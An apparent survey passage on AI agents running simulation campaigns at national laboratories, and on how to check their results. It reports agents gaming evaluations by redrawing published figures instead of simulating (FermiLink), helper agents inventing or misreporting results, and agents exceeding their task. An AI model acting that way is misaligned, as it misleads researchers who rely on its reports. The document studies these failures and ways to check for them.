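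Gil described another safeguard in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, saying that every part of the work had included a "red team" and a "blue team" from the first day. The red team uses AI to simulate an attack on the platform, the blue team defends, and both learn from the result. Such exercises are most useful against intruders. An agent that exceeds its task already has a valid login, so a team would have to test for that separately, for example by giving an agent a narrow task and checking whether it opened files it did not need.

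### Checkpoints in Pacific Northwest's ARCADIA

One laboratory, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, has publicly described where people fit into its agents' work. It is building a software platform called ARCADIA that connects AI agents, laboratory robots and data. A researcher can control an experiment by describing it in ordinary language. Bob Runkle, who directs the laboratory's robotics centre, says he can do this although he is "not a coder". A set of cooperating agents called SciLink helps with hypotheses, experimental design, simulations and analysis.

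PNNL says it is building in checkpoints where scientists confirm that an agent's actions or conclusions are sound before work continues. Checks on actions and checks on conclusions catch different mistakes. When the Los Alamos agent gave the wrong melting point for aluminium, a scientist reviewing its actions might have noticed the unsuitable method. A scientist who saw only the conclusion would have needed to know the right answer already or repeat the calculation. Checking actions can also stop a flawed calculation before it uses node-hours.

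For ARCADIA, PNNL's researchers are also designing digital twins, which are virtual copies of the robotic laboratories. These are meant to let users set up and calibrate an experiment before running it on real equipment.

The checkpoints partly conflict with the laboratory's other aim, that only the speed of the physical or biological process should limit the pace of discovery. If an automated experiment reaches a checkpoint every two hours and scientists are present for eight hours a day, the equipment can run for at most ten hours a day, including the two hours after the last approval. To run it for longer, the laboratory would have to employ scientists at night, space the checkpoints further apart or leave some steps unchecked. PNNL does not say how often its checkpoints occur or which steps need one.

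It also gives no figures on how well the checkpoints work. Useful figures would include the share of steps that scientists reject, the time they spend reviewing each step, and the number of errors they later find in work they had approved. If scientists approved every step within seconds, the checkpoints would offer little protection.

PNNL spends more than $5 million a year on the wider effort. Runkle wants autonomy to "touch every experiment in five years", but he adds that the touch may be very small. The laboratory could therefore reach this goal without giving agents much freedom.

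### The case for speed

Runkle argues that the United States is in a race for scientific advantage and must move as fast as it can. The executive order makes the same argument and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. Gil's argument is mainly economic. He told an audience in November that the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development, and that the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of that money within a decade, MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reported. He wants scientists to have enough computing power that only their imagination and ability limit them. On this view, delay also does harm, because a cancer treatment or a fusion reactor would arrive later.

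Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7 per cent a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Gil has also spoken of research going a hundred times faster. A gain of that size is more plausible for a single step than for research as a whole. Cindy Lee, writing for the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility at Berkeley Lab, reported that AI tools had cut months of work to minutes. But in July Monga described the gain from the same project as still to come, writing that it "will compress" data analysis from months to near real time.

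Even if the faster figure holds everywhere, it applies to only one stage of the work. If analysis takes a tenth of a project's time, an agent that did it instantly would shorten the project by a tenth. Researchers spend the rest waiting for instruments, preparing samples, arguing about what the results mean and checking them. Counting papers would not show whether productivity had doubled, because agents can write papers quickly even when the findings are wrong.

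### Concerns and the department's replies

LawAI's main safety concern is dual-use research, which can be used for harm as well as good. Work on microbes, for example, can lead to better crops or to more dangerous germs. LawAI argues that the government should modernise its oversight as AI and automated laboratories speed up such research. The department's published answer deals mostly with security, through vetting, access rules and simulated attacks. These measures keep out unauthorised people, but an approved user's agent could still come across something dangerous during legitimate work. Deciding what should happen then is a matter for research oversight rather than vetting or cybersecurity.

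By November 2026 there were also reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis, which Gil rejected in an interview for Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Whether funds were diverted matters for judging the mission, because scientific results gained at the expense of other research would not all be a net gain.

On its website, the department appears to say that the mission will not replace scientists, and describes it as "AI for discovery, not automation". That is hard to reconcile with the order, which lists automating research workflows among the purposes of agents. Runkle gives a more precise answer, that people should decide which questions are worth asking because that judgement is subjective and "should stay that way".

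## Simulation campaigns run by agents at US national laboratories

Laboratories in the Genesis Mission have already used agents to run simulation campaigns, which are large sets of related simulations. *Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (Pham, Tummalapalli et al., 2026), from Argonne, gives the most detailed account of a campaign at scale. It describes a group of agents that searched for materials that can collect water from air. In the largest full-length run, one written request led to 4,608 simulations on 256 nodes of Aurora, an Argonne supercomputer with more than 10,000 nodes.

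### Screening materials for water harvesting

The candidates were metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), crystals in which metal atoms and carbon-based molecules form a scaffold full of tiny pores. A good MOF for this purpose takes up a lot of water from humid air and releases most of it when the air is dry. The study ranked the materials by their working capacity:

working capacity = water held at 60% relative humidity − water held at 10% relative humidity.

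Each material therefore needs two simulations. The simulations use grand canonical Monte Carlo, in which the program repeatedly tries a random change, such as adding, removing or moving a water molecule in a pore. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule based on energy and humidity. The average number of water molecules in the pores gives the water uptake.

In their request, the researchers told the agents where to find a public database of 5,591 MOFs and asked for the best 20 per cent. They also specified the temperature, both humidity levels and the length of each simulation (two million cycles). They had chosen the formulas for the forces between atoms too, whereas the Los Alamos agent chose its own.

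### Why an agent can leave a large machine idle

Calling one tool and waiting for its result works well for a single simulation. But if an agent runs thousands of independent simulations this way, one at a time, most of the supercomputer sits idle.

Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. A study needs 600 simulations of 50 minutes each, and the computer has room for all 600 at once. An agent that runs them one at a time needs

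600 × 50 minutes = 500 hours,

or nearly 21 days, during which 599 of the 600 places stand empty. If all the simulations start together, the study takes 50 minutes.

Even if the agent starts each simulation without waiting for the previous one to finish, writing the calls one at a time causes delays. If the model takes five seconds to write each call, the last of the 600 simulations starts after about 50 minutes, so the study takes 100 minutes instead of 50. Writing the calls for 4,608 simulations would take 6.4 hours. To keep a large machine busy, one call has to start many simulations or several agents have to write calls at the same time, and the Argonne system allows both.

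### How the agents divide the work

A planner agent reads the request, splits it into independent tasks and gives them to executor agents. The number of executors depends on how many tasks the planner creates. Each executor calls simulation tools on a shared server through the Model Context Protocol.

These tools create simulation tasks for Parsl, the workflow software, which starts them on free processors across the nodes, tracks them and handles failures. One call can create a task for a single simulation or for a whole set, and the executors don't have to wait for one another. Ma, Brace and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Large Language Model Agent to High Performance Computing Resource*, had already linked an agent's tool calls to Parsl at Argonne. Pham's group extended this by dividing the work among several agents. When the simulations finish, an analyst agent gathers the results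 with a separate set of tools, ranks the materials and writes the answer.

This design also limits the effects of a model's mistakes. The executors never write commands for the scheduler, and the researchers evidently set the number of nodes themselves, since they were testing how speed depended on it. A bad decision could waste the nodes already assigned to a run, but the paper describes no tool that an agent could use to request more.

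All the agents used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It ran on Argonne's own inference service, which lets researchers use many language models on the centre's computers, according to AZoM's *ChemGraph Brings AI Agents to Automate Complex Chemistry Workflows*. Pham and colleagues chose an open-weight model partly because the fees for a commercial one could become a burden in long campaigns. Argonne is expanding the service with TARA, a machine with 672 nodes and 2,688 Nvidia chips, according to DonanımHaber's *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*.

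### Speed and failures on Aurora

To test whether the system could keep more nodes busy, the researchers increased the number of nodes from 1 to 256, giving each node nine materials, or 18 simulations. The total time stayed between about 5,500 and 8,000 seconds. Some variation was unavoidable because individual simulations took 1,600 to 4,400 seconds. At 256 nodes, that works out to between 2,000 and 3,000 simulations an hour, with the whole run using roughly 390 to 570 node-hours.

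The agents added 60 to 90 seconds to each run, or 0.8 to 1.6 per cent of the total time. Even if all 256 nodes sat idle for 90 seconds, only 6.4 node-hours would be lost. The bottleneck was largely gone, at least for simulations this long.

Another test covered the whole database, with 11,182 simulations on 8 to 256 nodes. The researchers cut each simulation to 50,000 cycles, a fortieth of the full length, so that eight nodes could finish within the time limit. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes up to 32, but efficiency fell to 64.9 per cent beyond that. If that figure applies to 256 nodes, they finished the work about 21 times as fast as eight nodes did. The agents' fixed 60 to 90 seconds probably contributed to the drop in efficiency, because they take up a larger share of a short run. Since this test used shortened simulations, the largest screening at full length covered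 2,304 materials, about two fifths of the database.

In the two tests, 21 of 25 runs finished (84 per cent). With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 94 per cent. The other four failed when the model called a tool with invalid arguments, which ended the whole workflow, and the researchers restarted them from the original request. A failure in the first call would lose a minute or two of work, while one during the final ranking could waste hundreds of node-hours. Pham and colleagues do not report when the four failures happened.

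### What the agents contributed

Most of the 2,304 materials had a working capacity below 1 mole of water per kilogram, too little to be practical. The best reached 7.06 moles, or about 127 grams of water per kilogram of material in each cycle. The paper presents these numbers as a first screening. Choosing a material would also depend on whether it survives repeated wetting and drying. The researchers did not compare the capacities with measurements. They counted a run as successful if it finished, whether or not its numbers were right.

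It is also unclear how much the agents improved on ordinary software. Pham and colleagues criticise conventional workflows for adapting poorly to intermediate results, but their campaign did not need to adapt. Every material got the same two simulations, and no result affected which simulation ran next. A programmer could have written the campaign as a Parsl script, which would have avoided the failures caused by a language model writing invalid arguments. The paper does not compare the agents with such a script, so it does not show how much human time they saved.

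A smaller test gives better evidence of what the agents add. The researchers made one request for simulations of water, carbon dioxide and nitrogen uptake under different conditions. The planner created three tasks, three executors ran them in parallel, and the analyst ranked the materials for each gas. Nobody had to change the code. This would help a chemist who knows what to simulate but cannot program a supercomputer, if somebody has already built the right simulation tool.

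No one approved any step between the request and the answer, so the system worked at the highest of the four degrees of autonomy. But the detailed request and narrow tools left the agents few decisions to make. The system records its tool calls and their outputs, which a reviewer could use to reconstruct a run.

### Choosing the next simulations at Livermore

Menon and colleagues gave their agents more scientific choices. Their system, MADA (Multi-Agent Design Assistant), ran on Tuolumne, a 1,152-node supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore. One agent builds the geometry for a simulation, another submits and monitors jobs, and a third analyses the results and proposes new designs. The problems came from fusion research, where a laser compresses a small fuel capsule and unstable boundaries between materials can spoil the compression.

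The largest campaign had about 1,800 runs and concerned the instability that develops when a heavy fluid accelerates into a lighter one. The aim was to find settings that kept the two fluids apart. At each point in the simulation, let α be the share of heavy fluid. The mixing score is the average of

4α(1 − α)

over the whole area. It is 0 if the fluids are completely separate and 1 if they are evenly mixed everywhere.

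MADA began with 200 runs across ten settings, two of which determined the wave pattern of the initial disturbance. The two best designs had different patterns. MADA then proposed 1,000 runs around the best design, 420 around the second-best, and two smaller studies that swapped their patterns. The smallest study, with 60 runs, combined the best design's pattern with settings close to those of the second-best. It produced the lowest mixing score of the campaign, 0.0179, compared with 0.0244 in the initial sweep and 0.0202 in the 1,000-run study.

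Here the agent's choice affected the result. Menon and colleagues argue that refining only the best initial design would have missed the one that ended up performing best. They are probably right, but they did not run a conventional optimiser on this problem, and one that treated the wave pattern as another setting might have tried the same combination.

After fully autonomous agents wasted computing time, the group began requiring a person to approve each follow-on study. The agent's written reason for swapping the patterns helped the experts judge the proposal. But one approval could release 1,000 runs of 10 to 15 minutes each, or 167 to 250 hours of simulation. An expert could assess the strategy when approving a study, but catching a fault in the input files would have required another check.

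#### How well the agents searched

MADA's other studies give a better idea of how good its choices were. In one, Menon and colleagues compared five MADA runs with 100 runs of a standard optimiser. Both searched for surface shapes that would produce the shortest or longest jet of copper after an impact. The researchers replaced the simulation with a neural network that imitates it and produces a result in about 10 milliseconds instead of 30 minutes.

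All five MADA runs found the best known design for the shortest jet within 40 tries, while many of the optimiser's runs got stuck on worse ones. This task may have been easy for a language model because the answer, a flat surface, is what basic physics would suggest. When the goal was the longest jet, the MADA runs settled on a good design but missed the best one. Menon and colleagues conclude that combining the agents' search with other optimisation methods could improve it.

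In the remaining study, MADA tested 40 designs in about 40 minutes and improved the score by 10 per cent, from 4.1 to 3.7. The goal was a boundary between two materials that moved fast but stayed flat. Lower scores were better, and the formula simplifies to

score = 15d² + 4 / (1 + v),

where d is how far the middle of the boundary strays from the average position of its ends, and v is the boundary's average speed. A flat boundary that did not move at all would score exactly 4. The starting design was thus slightly worse than no movement, and the improvement was real but modest. Menon and colleagues estimate that an expert would typically need days for a comparable study. They did not time an expert doing it.

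Agents also made fewer errors with tools that did one narrow job. If an agent enters an impossible value, the tool returns a specific error message, and the agent can correct the value and resubmit. A similar check might have prevented some of the four failed runs on Aurora.

### Argonne's agents for atomistic simulation

Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (August 2026) announced a system that runs molecular dynamics simulations from start to finish. *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, December 2025) had already given the technical details. The agents worked on Carbon, a cluster at Argonne's Center for Nanoscale Materials, or on a local computer. The study is therefore evidence about automating a simulation method, but not about using the full capacity of a leadership-class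 supercomputer.

The system has eleven agents. A user names a material and a property, and an administrator agent passes the work to specialist agents that create the crystal structure, search the web for an interatomic potential, write the LAMMPS script, send the job to the cluster and analyse the output. In one study of vibrations in gold, the first script failed because it contained invalid commands. The agents corrected them, then prepared and ran 192 more calculations in a batch.

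The agents also assess images. To find a melting point, the system first needs a sample that is half solid and half liquid. A model that can interpret images checks the last frame of the simulation and has the job rerun with changes if the sample is not about half melted. It later checks whether the sample has melted completely. The researchers wrote this procedure into the system in advance. The Los Alamos agent lacked this general method when it gave the wrong melting point for aluminium.

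When a job crashes, a reviewer agent reads the error, helps fix the script and tries again until the simulation runs without errors. The user can step in with advice. The paper gives no maximum number of attempts, and a cap would be sensible on a busy shared machine.

#### How the human check worked

Vriza and colleagues compared the agents' results with a human expert's for six metals, alloys and other crystals. For five of them, the spacing of the atoms and the energy that holds the crystal together matched exactly. For the sixth, a gold–copper alloy, the spacing differed by 0.2 per cent and the energy by 0.018 per cent. The article's summary of the average error still contains a placeholder, "below x%".

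The close agreement is unsurprising, because the expert used the structures and potentials that the agents had chosen, and repeating a deterministic calculation on the same files should give the same number. The check tested the agents' scripts and their reading of the output, but could not reveal a poor choice of potential. Mohanty and colleagues partly avoided this problem with ChatAtom by comparing its results with outside reference values.

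The results for titanium show another weakness. In its hexagonal crystal, two edges of the repeating unit have equal length by definition, but both the agents and the expert listed them as 2.964 and 2.567 ångströms. The smaller number is the larger one multiplied by the sine of 60 degrees, which gives the height of the slanted unit, not the length of its edge. Both seem to have copied the wrong quantity from the output, so their values agreed perfectly in the comparison.

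According to Argonne National Laboratory, the system helps novices use tools traditionally reserved for experts. But Vriza and colleagues write that choosing a potential requires human scientific oversight because the choice affects the results more than anything else. A novice can start the simulation but lacks the expertise to provide that oversight. The system would be safer for beginners if it offered only potentials that a specialist had approved for the property being studied.

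### AlphaEvolve's code changes on Frontier

Researchers at Oak Ridge connected Google's AlphaEvolve to Frontier through an early-access scheme to make scientific simulation programs faster and more energy-efficient, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*.

A person gives AlphaEvolve a program and a way to score it. Language models propose many altered versions, automatic tests score them, and the best become the starting point for the next round (The Decoder, *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*). The models choose which changes to try, but the person's scoring method determines what counts as better.

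A score based only on speed could favour code that gives inaccurate results. For example, a version that stores some of its numbers with fewer digits might run faster, but small rounding errors could build up and spoil a long simulation. The Oak Ridge team encouraged this technique, called mixed precision, but designed its scoring to emphasise correct results. Experts must also test and review the new code before it becomes part of a scientific application, because a hidden fault could affect every later study that uses the program, whereas a bad script normally affects only one study.

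Oscar Hernandez, a senior computer scientist at Oak Ridge, told MeriTalk that finding some program improvements now took "something like days", when it could previously take months or even years. MeriTalk did not name the programs or report how much faster they ran. Google has reported a gain of up to 32.5 per cent for one component of its own AI software, which makes improvements on Frontier plausible but does not show how large they are.

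### A general research agent and links between facilities

Some developers have tried to build agents that can work across different kinds of simulation. Los Alamos's URSA (Universal Research and Scientific Agent) combines agents that plan research, form hypotheses and carry out computations. Somasundaram and colleagues built their LAMMPS agent as a tightly structured layer on top of URSA's more autonomous agents because atomistic simulations are so complex. Their experience is consistent with Livermore's preference for narrow tools and suggests that general agents still need a good deal of specialist structure to do this work reliably.

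Each of these campaigns was also limited to a single laboratory. *Empowering Scientific Workflows with Federated Agents* (Alok Kamatar and colleagues, 2026) describes Academy, middleware (software that connects other programs) for agents at different facilities. An agent at an X-ray source could ask another at a computing centre to simulate a sample while the experiment was still running. Diamond Agent attempts a separate task, choosing the best machine for a job from among four US supercomputers.

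### What people decided in advance

In all four main cases, people set the goal and supplied the scientific method or the means of scoring. The parts of the work left to the agents varied among the cases.

| System and machine | What people fixed | What the agents chose | Who checked the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOF screening, Aurora | Materials, conditions, simulation method and length | How to divide the work and which tools to call | The developers, without comparing it with measurements |
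| MADA, Tuolumne | Goal, ranges of settings, simulation programs and scoring | Which designs to simulate next | Experts, who could review results between rounds |
| Atomistic agents, Carbon | Property and general procedure | Structure, potential, script details and when a sample had melted | An expert using the same structures and potentials |
| AlphaEvolve, Frontier | Starting program, goal and scoring | Changes to the code | Automatic tests, then experts |

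The Aurora runs are good evidence that agents can operate a known simulation method on hundreds of nodes with little delay. MADA's campaign suggests that they can also make useful choices about what to simulate next, but it is a single example. Neither shows that an agent can invent a sound method or recognise when the chosen one is unsuitable. Keçeli, who worked on the Aurora system and its predecessor ChemGraph, told AZoM that ChemGraph was meant to "put all of our expert knowledge about workflows" into automation that users could talk to.

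Almost all of the evidence also comes from the people who built or deployed the systems, who chose the problems, ran the tests and reported the results. Independent tests of correctness are therefore needed. The claims about saved time are even weaker because they rest on estimates. A timed comparison with experienced users would be much better evidence, as it would be for SCNet's agent.

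## Tests of whether agents' scientific results are correct

When developers report that an agent succeeded, they may mean that the job finished, that it performed the intended computation, or that the agent's conclusion follows from the output. The Argonne researchers who screened materials on Aurora, for example, counted a run as successful if it finished. But a job can finish even if its settings were wrong, and an agent can overstate the results of a correct computation in its report.

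An agent's report may not show that a setting was wrong. The program QuTiP simulates small quantum systems as they lose energy to their surroundings. Its user supplies a spectral density, a function that describes how strongly the surroundings act on the system at each frequency. *FermiLink* (Meng, Bocanegra Vargas et al., 2026) found that the definitions of this function in a published paper and in QuTiP's documentation differed by a factor of two.

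Suppose an agent copies the paper's formula into QuTiP unchanged and so doubles the spectral density. If the surroundings affect the system only weakly, it loses energy at a rate proportional to the spectral density, so a state that should last, say, 10 picoseconds lasts 5 in the simulation. The program runs without an error, the graph shows a smooth decay, and the agent reports a lifetime of 5 picoseconds with a small uncertainty from the fit. A reader would have to compare the paper's definition of the spectral density with QuTiP's, or already know the right lifetime, to notice the mistake.

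### What Dr. Sai's success rate counts

Dr. Sai is a group of six agents that analyse data from the Beijing Spectrometer (BESIII), a particle detector at a collider in Beijing. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Dr.Sai*, a conference abstract from May 2026, an overall success rate of over 90 per cent on "multiple simple analysis chains". The abstract does not define success or give the number of runs. The figure is easily confused with the 90 per cent accuracy that Li (2026), in *China rolls out AI system to speed scientific research*, gave for a literature assistant from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

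*DrSai*, a longer paper by the developers (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), does define overall success: a run must produce two graphs, one showing the distribution of the measured quantity and one showing a curve fitted to the data. The team gave the agents ten requests and repeated each one ten times with each of eight language models. Every run had twelve steps, and the agents could retry each step up to nine times. Fitting the curve is the ninth step and calculating the physical result comes later, so a run could count as a success without producing the number the physicist wanted.

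The team tested accuracy separately, by having Dr. Sai measure branching fractions. A branching fraction is the share of a particle's decays that produce a particular set of other particles. The agents calculated it as

branching fraction = signal events / (parent particles × detection efficiency × fraction for later decays).

The data came from a simulation of 107.7 million collisions, so the team knew the right answers. Of the results for ten kinds of decay, nine were within 5 per cent of the true value, and the tenth, for the rarest decay, was 15 per cent too low. All ten were within two standard uncertainties of the true values, which is good evidence that Dr. Sai can do this calculation for these kinds of decay.

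Dr. Sai did much worse on a decay that produces an extra pair of pions, which are light particles. Its result was 0.986 per thousand, with a combined uncertainty of 0.076, but the true value was 0.638. He et al. attribute the error to a biased estimate of the detection efficiency. The calculation divides by this efficiency, so an estimate 35 per cent too low would explain the error. The wrong result had the same form as the correct ones, a value with two uncertainties, and with real data the team would have had no true value to compare it with.

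The developers excluded decays with an extra pion pair from the ten-decay accuracy test because the system's logic could not handle them. But one of the ten requests in the success test concerned such a decay, and a run on it counted as a success if both graphs existed.

Dr. Sai's stated uncertainties are also incomplete. They cover five of the nine sources of systematic uncertainty that a publication in this field would normally consider. They omit, for example, the effect of choosing a different fitting method.

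Most failures in the success test happened when agents chose the wrong tool or gave a tool badly formed settings. Some newer models were worse at calling tools than older ones. The agents also depended heavily on code that physicists had prepared. When the developers switched off the part that turns an agent's settings into working analysis code, the success rate at that stage fell to zero. The test therefore measures how well agents operate an established procedure.

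In January 2026, Li (2026), one of Dr. Sai's developers, presented a plan for users to review and correct the analysis script before the agents run it. A physicist could then catch an unsuitable method before the jobs start, but a badly estimated efficiency would appear only later.

#### The HepAI platform

Dr. Sai is one of the agents on HepAI, a platform at the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing that provides language models, data and computing, and records agents' actions. Use of the platform's models grew from 2 billion tokens in January 2026 to 131 billion in June, when HepAI had 1,335 users (Zhang, 2026, *AI Platform & Agents for Large Scientific Facilities*). These figures cover all use of the models, so they do not measure how much scientific work the agents do.

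Another HepAI agent, Rongzai, works out crystal structures from neutron measurements and is open to outside users. Zhang reports that it produces human-level results about five times faster, with a mismatch of around 5 per cent between the calculated and measured patterns. A small mismatch means that the proposed structure fits the data, but a wrong structure can sometimes fit just as well.

### FermiLink's simulations with 44 programs

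FermiLink is a harness from the University of Delaware that gives a coding agent the source code of a scientific program and short instructions for using it. In early 2026, its developers tested it with OpenAI's Codex on 132 tasks, each of which was to reproduce one figure from a published paper using the paper's program and settings. A separate AI agent picked three figures for each of 44 programs, without considering how hard they were to reproduce. Two people judged the quality of each reproduction, and a third settled disagreements.

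| What the agent did | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the simulation and matched the figure closely | 30 | 22.7% |
| Ran the simulation and matched the general pattern | 35 | 26.5% |
| Ran the simulation and got a substantially different figure | 9 | 6.8% |
| Redrew the figure without running the simulation | 44 | 33.3% |
| Produced no figure | 14 | 10.6% |

In 23 per cent of tasks, the agent ran a new simulation that closely matched the paper. The success rate would have been 89 per cent if the developers had counted every task that ended with a graph, as the Dr. Sai team did. Some papers leave out information needed to repeat the work, so a poor match was not always the agent's fault. The tasks that produced no graph often involved incomplete supplementary data.

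The redrawn figures show a weakness in tests with published answers. In those 44 tasks, the agent plotted data that the papers' authors had released or read values off the published image. Meng and colleagues call reading values off the image functionally copying. A judge who saw only the final graph might have rated a copy above a real simulation, because a copied curve matches almost perfectly. The judges could tell the difference only by checking how the agent had made the graph.

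*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an agent that repeated a published analysis for a particle collider. The researchers told it not to adjust its work to match the published numbers. They call the study a proof of concept and propose a benchmark of many past analyses, which would measure accuracy, recovery from failures, human interventions and the time researchers spend. The last two measures would help show how much work such agents save.

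FermiLink's developers also tested the agent on an unpublished study, in which a postdoctoral researcher had spent about two months simulating polaritons, which are hybrids of light and matter. The agent received the scientific goals and a list of the figures to produce. Within 24 hours it wrote a report that, by the developers' own assessment, contained all the study's major findings. The developers acknowledge that they already knew which settings were worth simulating. The test is good evidence that the agent could carry out a detailed plan, but the agent did not have to devise one.

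### ASCEND's recorded cases

ASCEND, from North Carolina State and Duke universities, usually runs an agent on a researcher's laptop and sends jobs from there to a cluster. Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026) supervised all four cases they report in *ASCEND*. They kept the programs, logs and results but no transcripts of the agent's work, so an outsider cannot tell which decisions the agent made alone.

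In one case, the researchers planted a fault that made a job crash after about two and a half minutes. The agent changed one line, and the corrected job started 29 seconds after the crash was logged and ran to the end. The researchers had written an independent check of the numbers but had not yet run it, so this case shows only that the repaired job finished.

In another case, the agent worked with a published weather model. The model's developer had released a year of forecasts but no working copy of the model, so the agent repeated only the comparison between forecasts and actual weather. The original paper did not fully explain how to smooth the data. The agent tried three versions of the smoothing and chose the one that best matched the published curves, which agreed with them to within 2.4 per cent on average. Liu and colleagues point out that because the agent used the match to choose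 the version, the match cannot also confirm that the choice was correct.

The other two cases concerned r.avaflow, a program of 12,693 lines that simulates landslides and similar flows. The agent changed it to use many processor cores at once, which cut a long run from about twelve hours to about two. The researchers required the new version's output to match the old version's bit for bit. When it didn't, the agent looked for the cause and found two faults in the original program.

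One of these faults silently erased parts of the simulated flow at its front edge. After two simulated minutes, the flow covered 13 per cent fewer grid cells than it should have, and after thirty minutes its height was wrong by up to 33 metres. The original program had run without crashing and produced plausible output. Two independent analysis tools confirmed the faults, so this finding does not depend on trusting the agent.

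ASCEND also includes an optional program that checks job requests against a computing centre's rules. It rejected 29 of 30 deliberately improper requests and held the other for human approval, but it refused 3 of 14 legitimate ones. None of the four cases used the program, and it would not have detected the faults in r.avaflow, because a permitted job can still give a wrong answer.

### When the conclusion does not follow

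Writing a research paper also requires deciding what evidence would answer the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using questions from two unpublished papers about AI. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the two resulting papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

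The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems on rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. People had to repair one fault in the harness. The agents also found five cases of their helper agents inventing or misreporting results, and kept those results out of the final papers.

The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the reasoning. One question was how to detect that a new table of data differs from the data a model learned from. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, and none worked. It then argued that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". A few failed attempts could not support that conclusion, even if every experiment was correct. The agent had rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and had about 110 hours left, but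 it never started over with a different one.

Feedback from an AI reviewer built into the setup did not solve the problem. The reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to run better experiments.

The study was small, and its reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. The team reran one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own harness and saw most of the same failures. They plan to test newer models.

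The subject was AI research, so the rejections do not show that agents would fail at physical simulation. The task probably explains more of the difference from FermiLink's polariton test than the subject does. FermiLink's agent had specific figures to produce, whereas these agents had to decide what to measure and when to give up on an idea. An agent given only a broad question to research on a supercomputer faces the same decisions, and a wrong one could use up a large allocation on sound simulations that do not answer the question.

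### How errors build up over many steps

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can often produce a flawed study, because a long study has many steps. Suppose a study has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

About two studies in five would therefore contain at least one error. For 95 per cent of studies to be free of errors, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

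The calculation assumes that all steps are equally reliable and that no later step corrects an earlier mistake. It also assumes that errors are independent, which is the most doubtful assumption because one misunderstanding can cause errors in several steps in a row. If errors cluster in this way, more studies will be free of them. With the same 99 per cent accuracy per step, the share of error-free studies could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no study had more than one error, to 99 per cent, if all the errors fell in the same few studies.

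### How many runs a person must check

A person cannot repeat every simulation in a large campaign but can check a random sample. Suppose 2 per cent of the runs are wrong. The chance that a sample of n runs contains no wrong ones is 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one, the person needs

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

The person must therefore check 149 runs. At ten minutes each, that takes about 25 hours.

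This assumes that the campaign is much larger than the sample, and that the person draws runs at random and recognises every wrong one. If they overlook half of the wrong runs, they need to check 299 runs. Finding one wrong run also doesn't fix the rest. In a campaign of 4,608 simulations, the size of the largest full-length run on Aurora, a 2 per cent error rate would mean about 92 wrong results.

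Random sampling works best for errors scattered across a campaign. If a wrong setting affects every run, one careful check can be enough to find it. In a search for the best material, a reviewer should check the top candidates as well as a random sample, because an error that makes a material look better than it is will push it up the ranking.

### Checks that catch wrong results

#### Recomputing from the raw output

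The simplest check is to recalculate the reported result from the program's raw output. This catches mistakes in averaging, units and copying, as well as numbers the agent made up. When the ASCEND team recalculated its speed measurements from the recorded data, it found that one set used the wrong unit and understated the speed by about 7 per cent. Recalculating would not catch the doubled spectral density in QuTiP, because the raw output would already be wrong.

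#### Known test cases

A person can also give the agent a problem with a known answer. The ASCEND team used the spread of heat across a flat surface, which has an exact mathematical solution, and Dr. Sai's developers used simulated collisions. Such a test can reveal a wrong method as well as a wrong number. However, it gives little evidence of how the agent will perform in situations the test does not include. Dr. Sai did well on ten decays but not on the decay with the extra pions.

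The program that judges the test can be wrong too. The ASCEND team deliberately put ten errors into the heat calculation to test its checking program, which at first detected six. Three of the misses came from faults in the trial's setup. The fourth was a real gap in the checking program, which had relaxed its standard to match a run that stored its numbers with too few digits.

In another trial, the team's grading program first gave ASCEND 10 out of 10 and an ordinary coding agent 6 out of 10. The program had misread the ordinary agent's scripts, and after corrections both agents scored 10.

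#### Conservation laws

Physical laws provide a check on results even when nobody knows the correct answer. Electric charge must be the same before and after a particle decay, and Dr. Sai's coordinating agent is instructed to look for violations. In a landslide simulation, a person can compare the volume of material at the start and end, allowing for any the flow picks up. That comparison might have revealed that r.avaflow was erasing flow.

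A simulation can obey every physical law and still be wrong. If an agent simulates copper when the user asked for aluminium, the simulation can conserve energy anyway. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* that if a machine-learning method does not guarantee physical consistency, researchers must test it over the whole range in which they use it. A model that conserves energy at low temperatures might not do so at high ones.

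#### A second program or method

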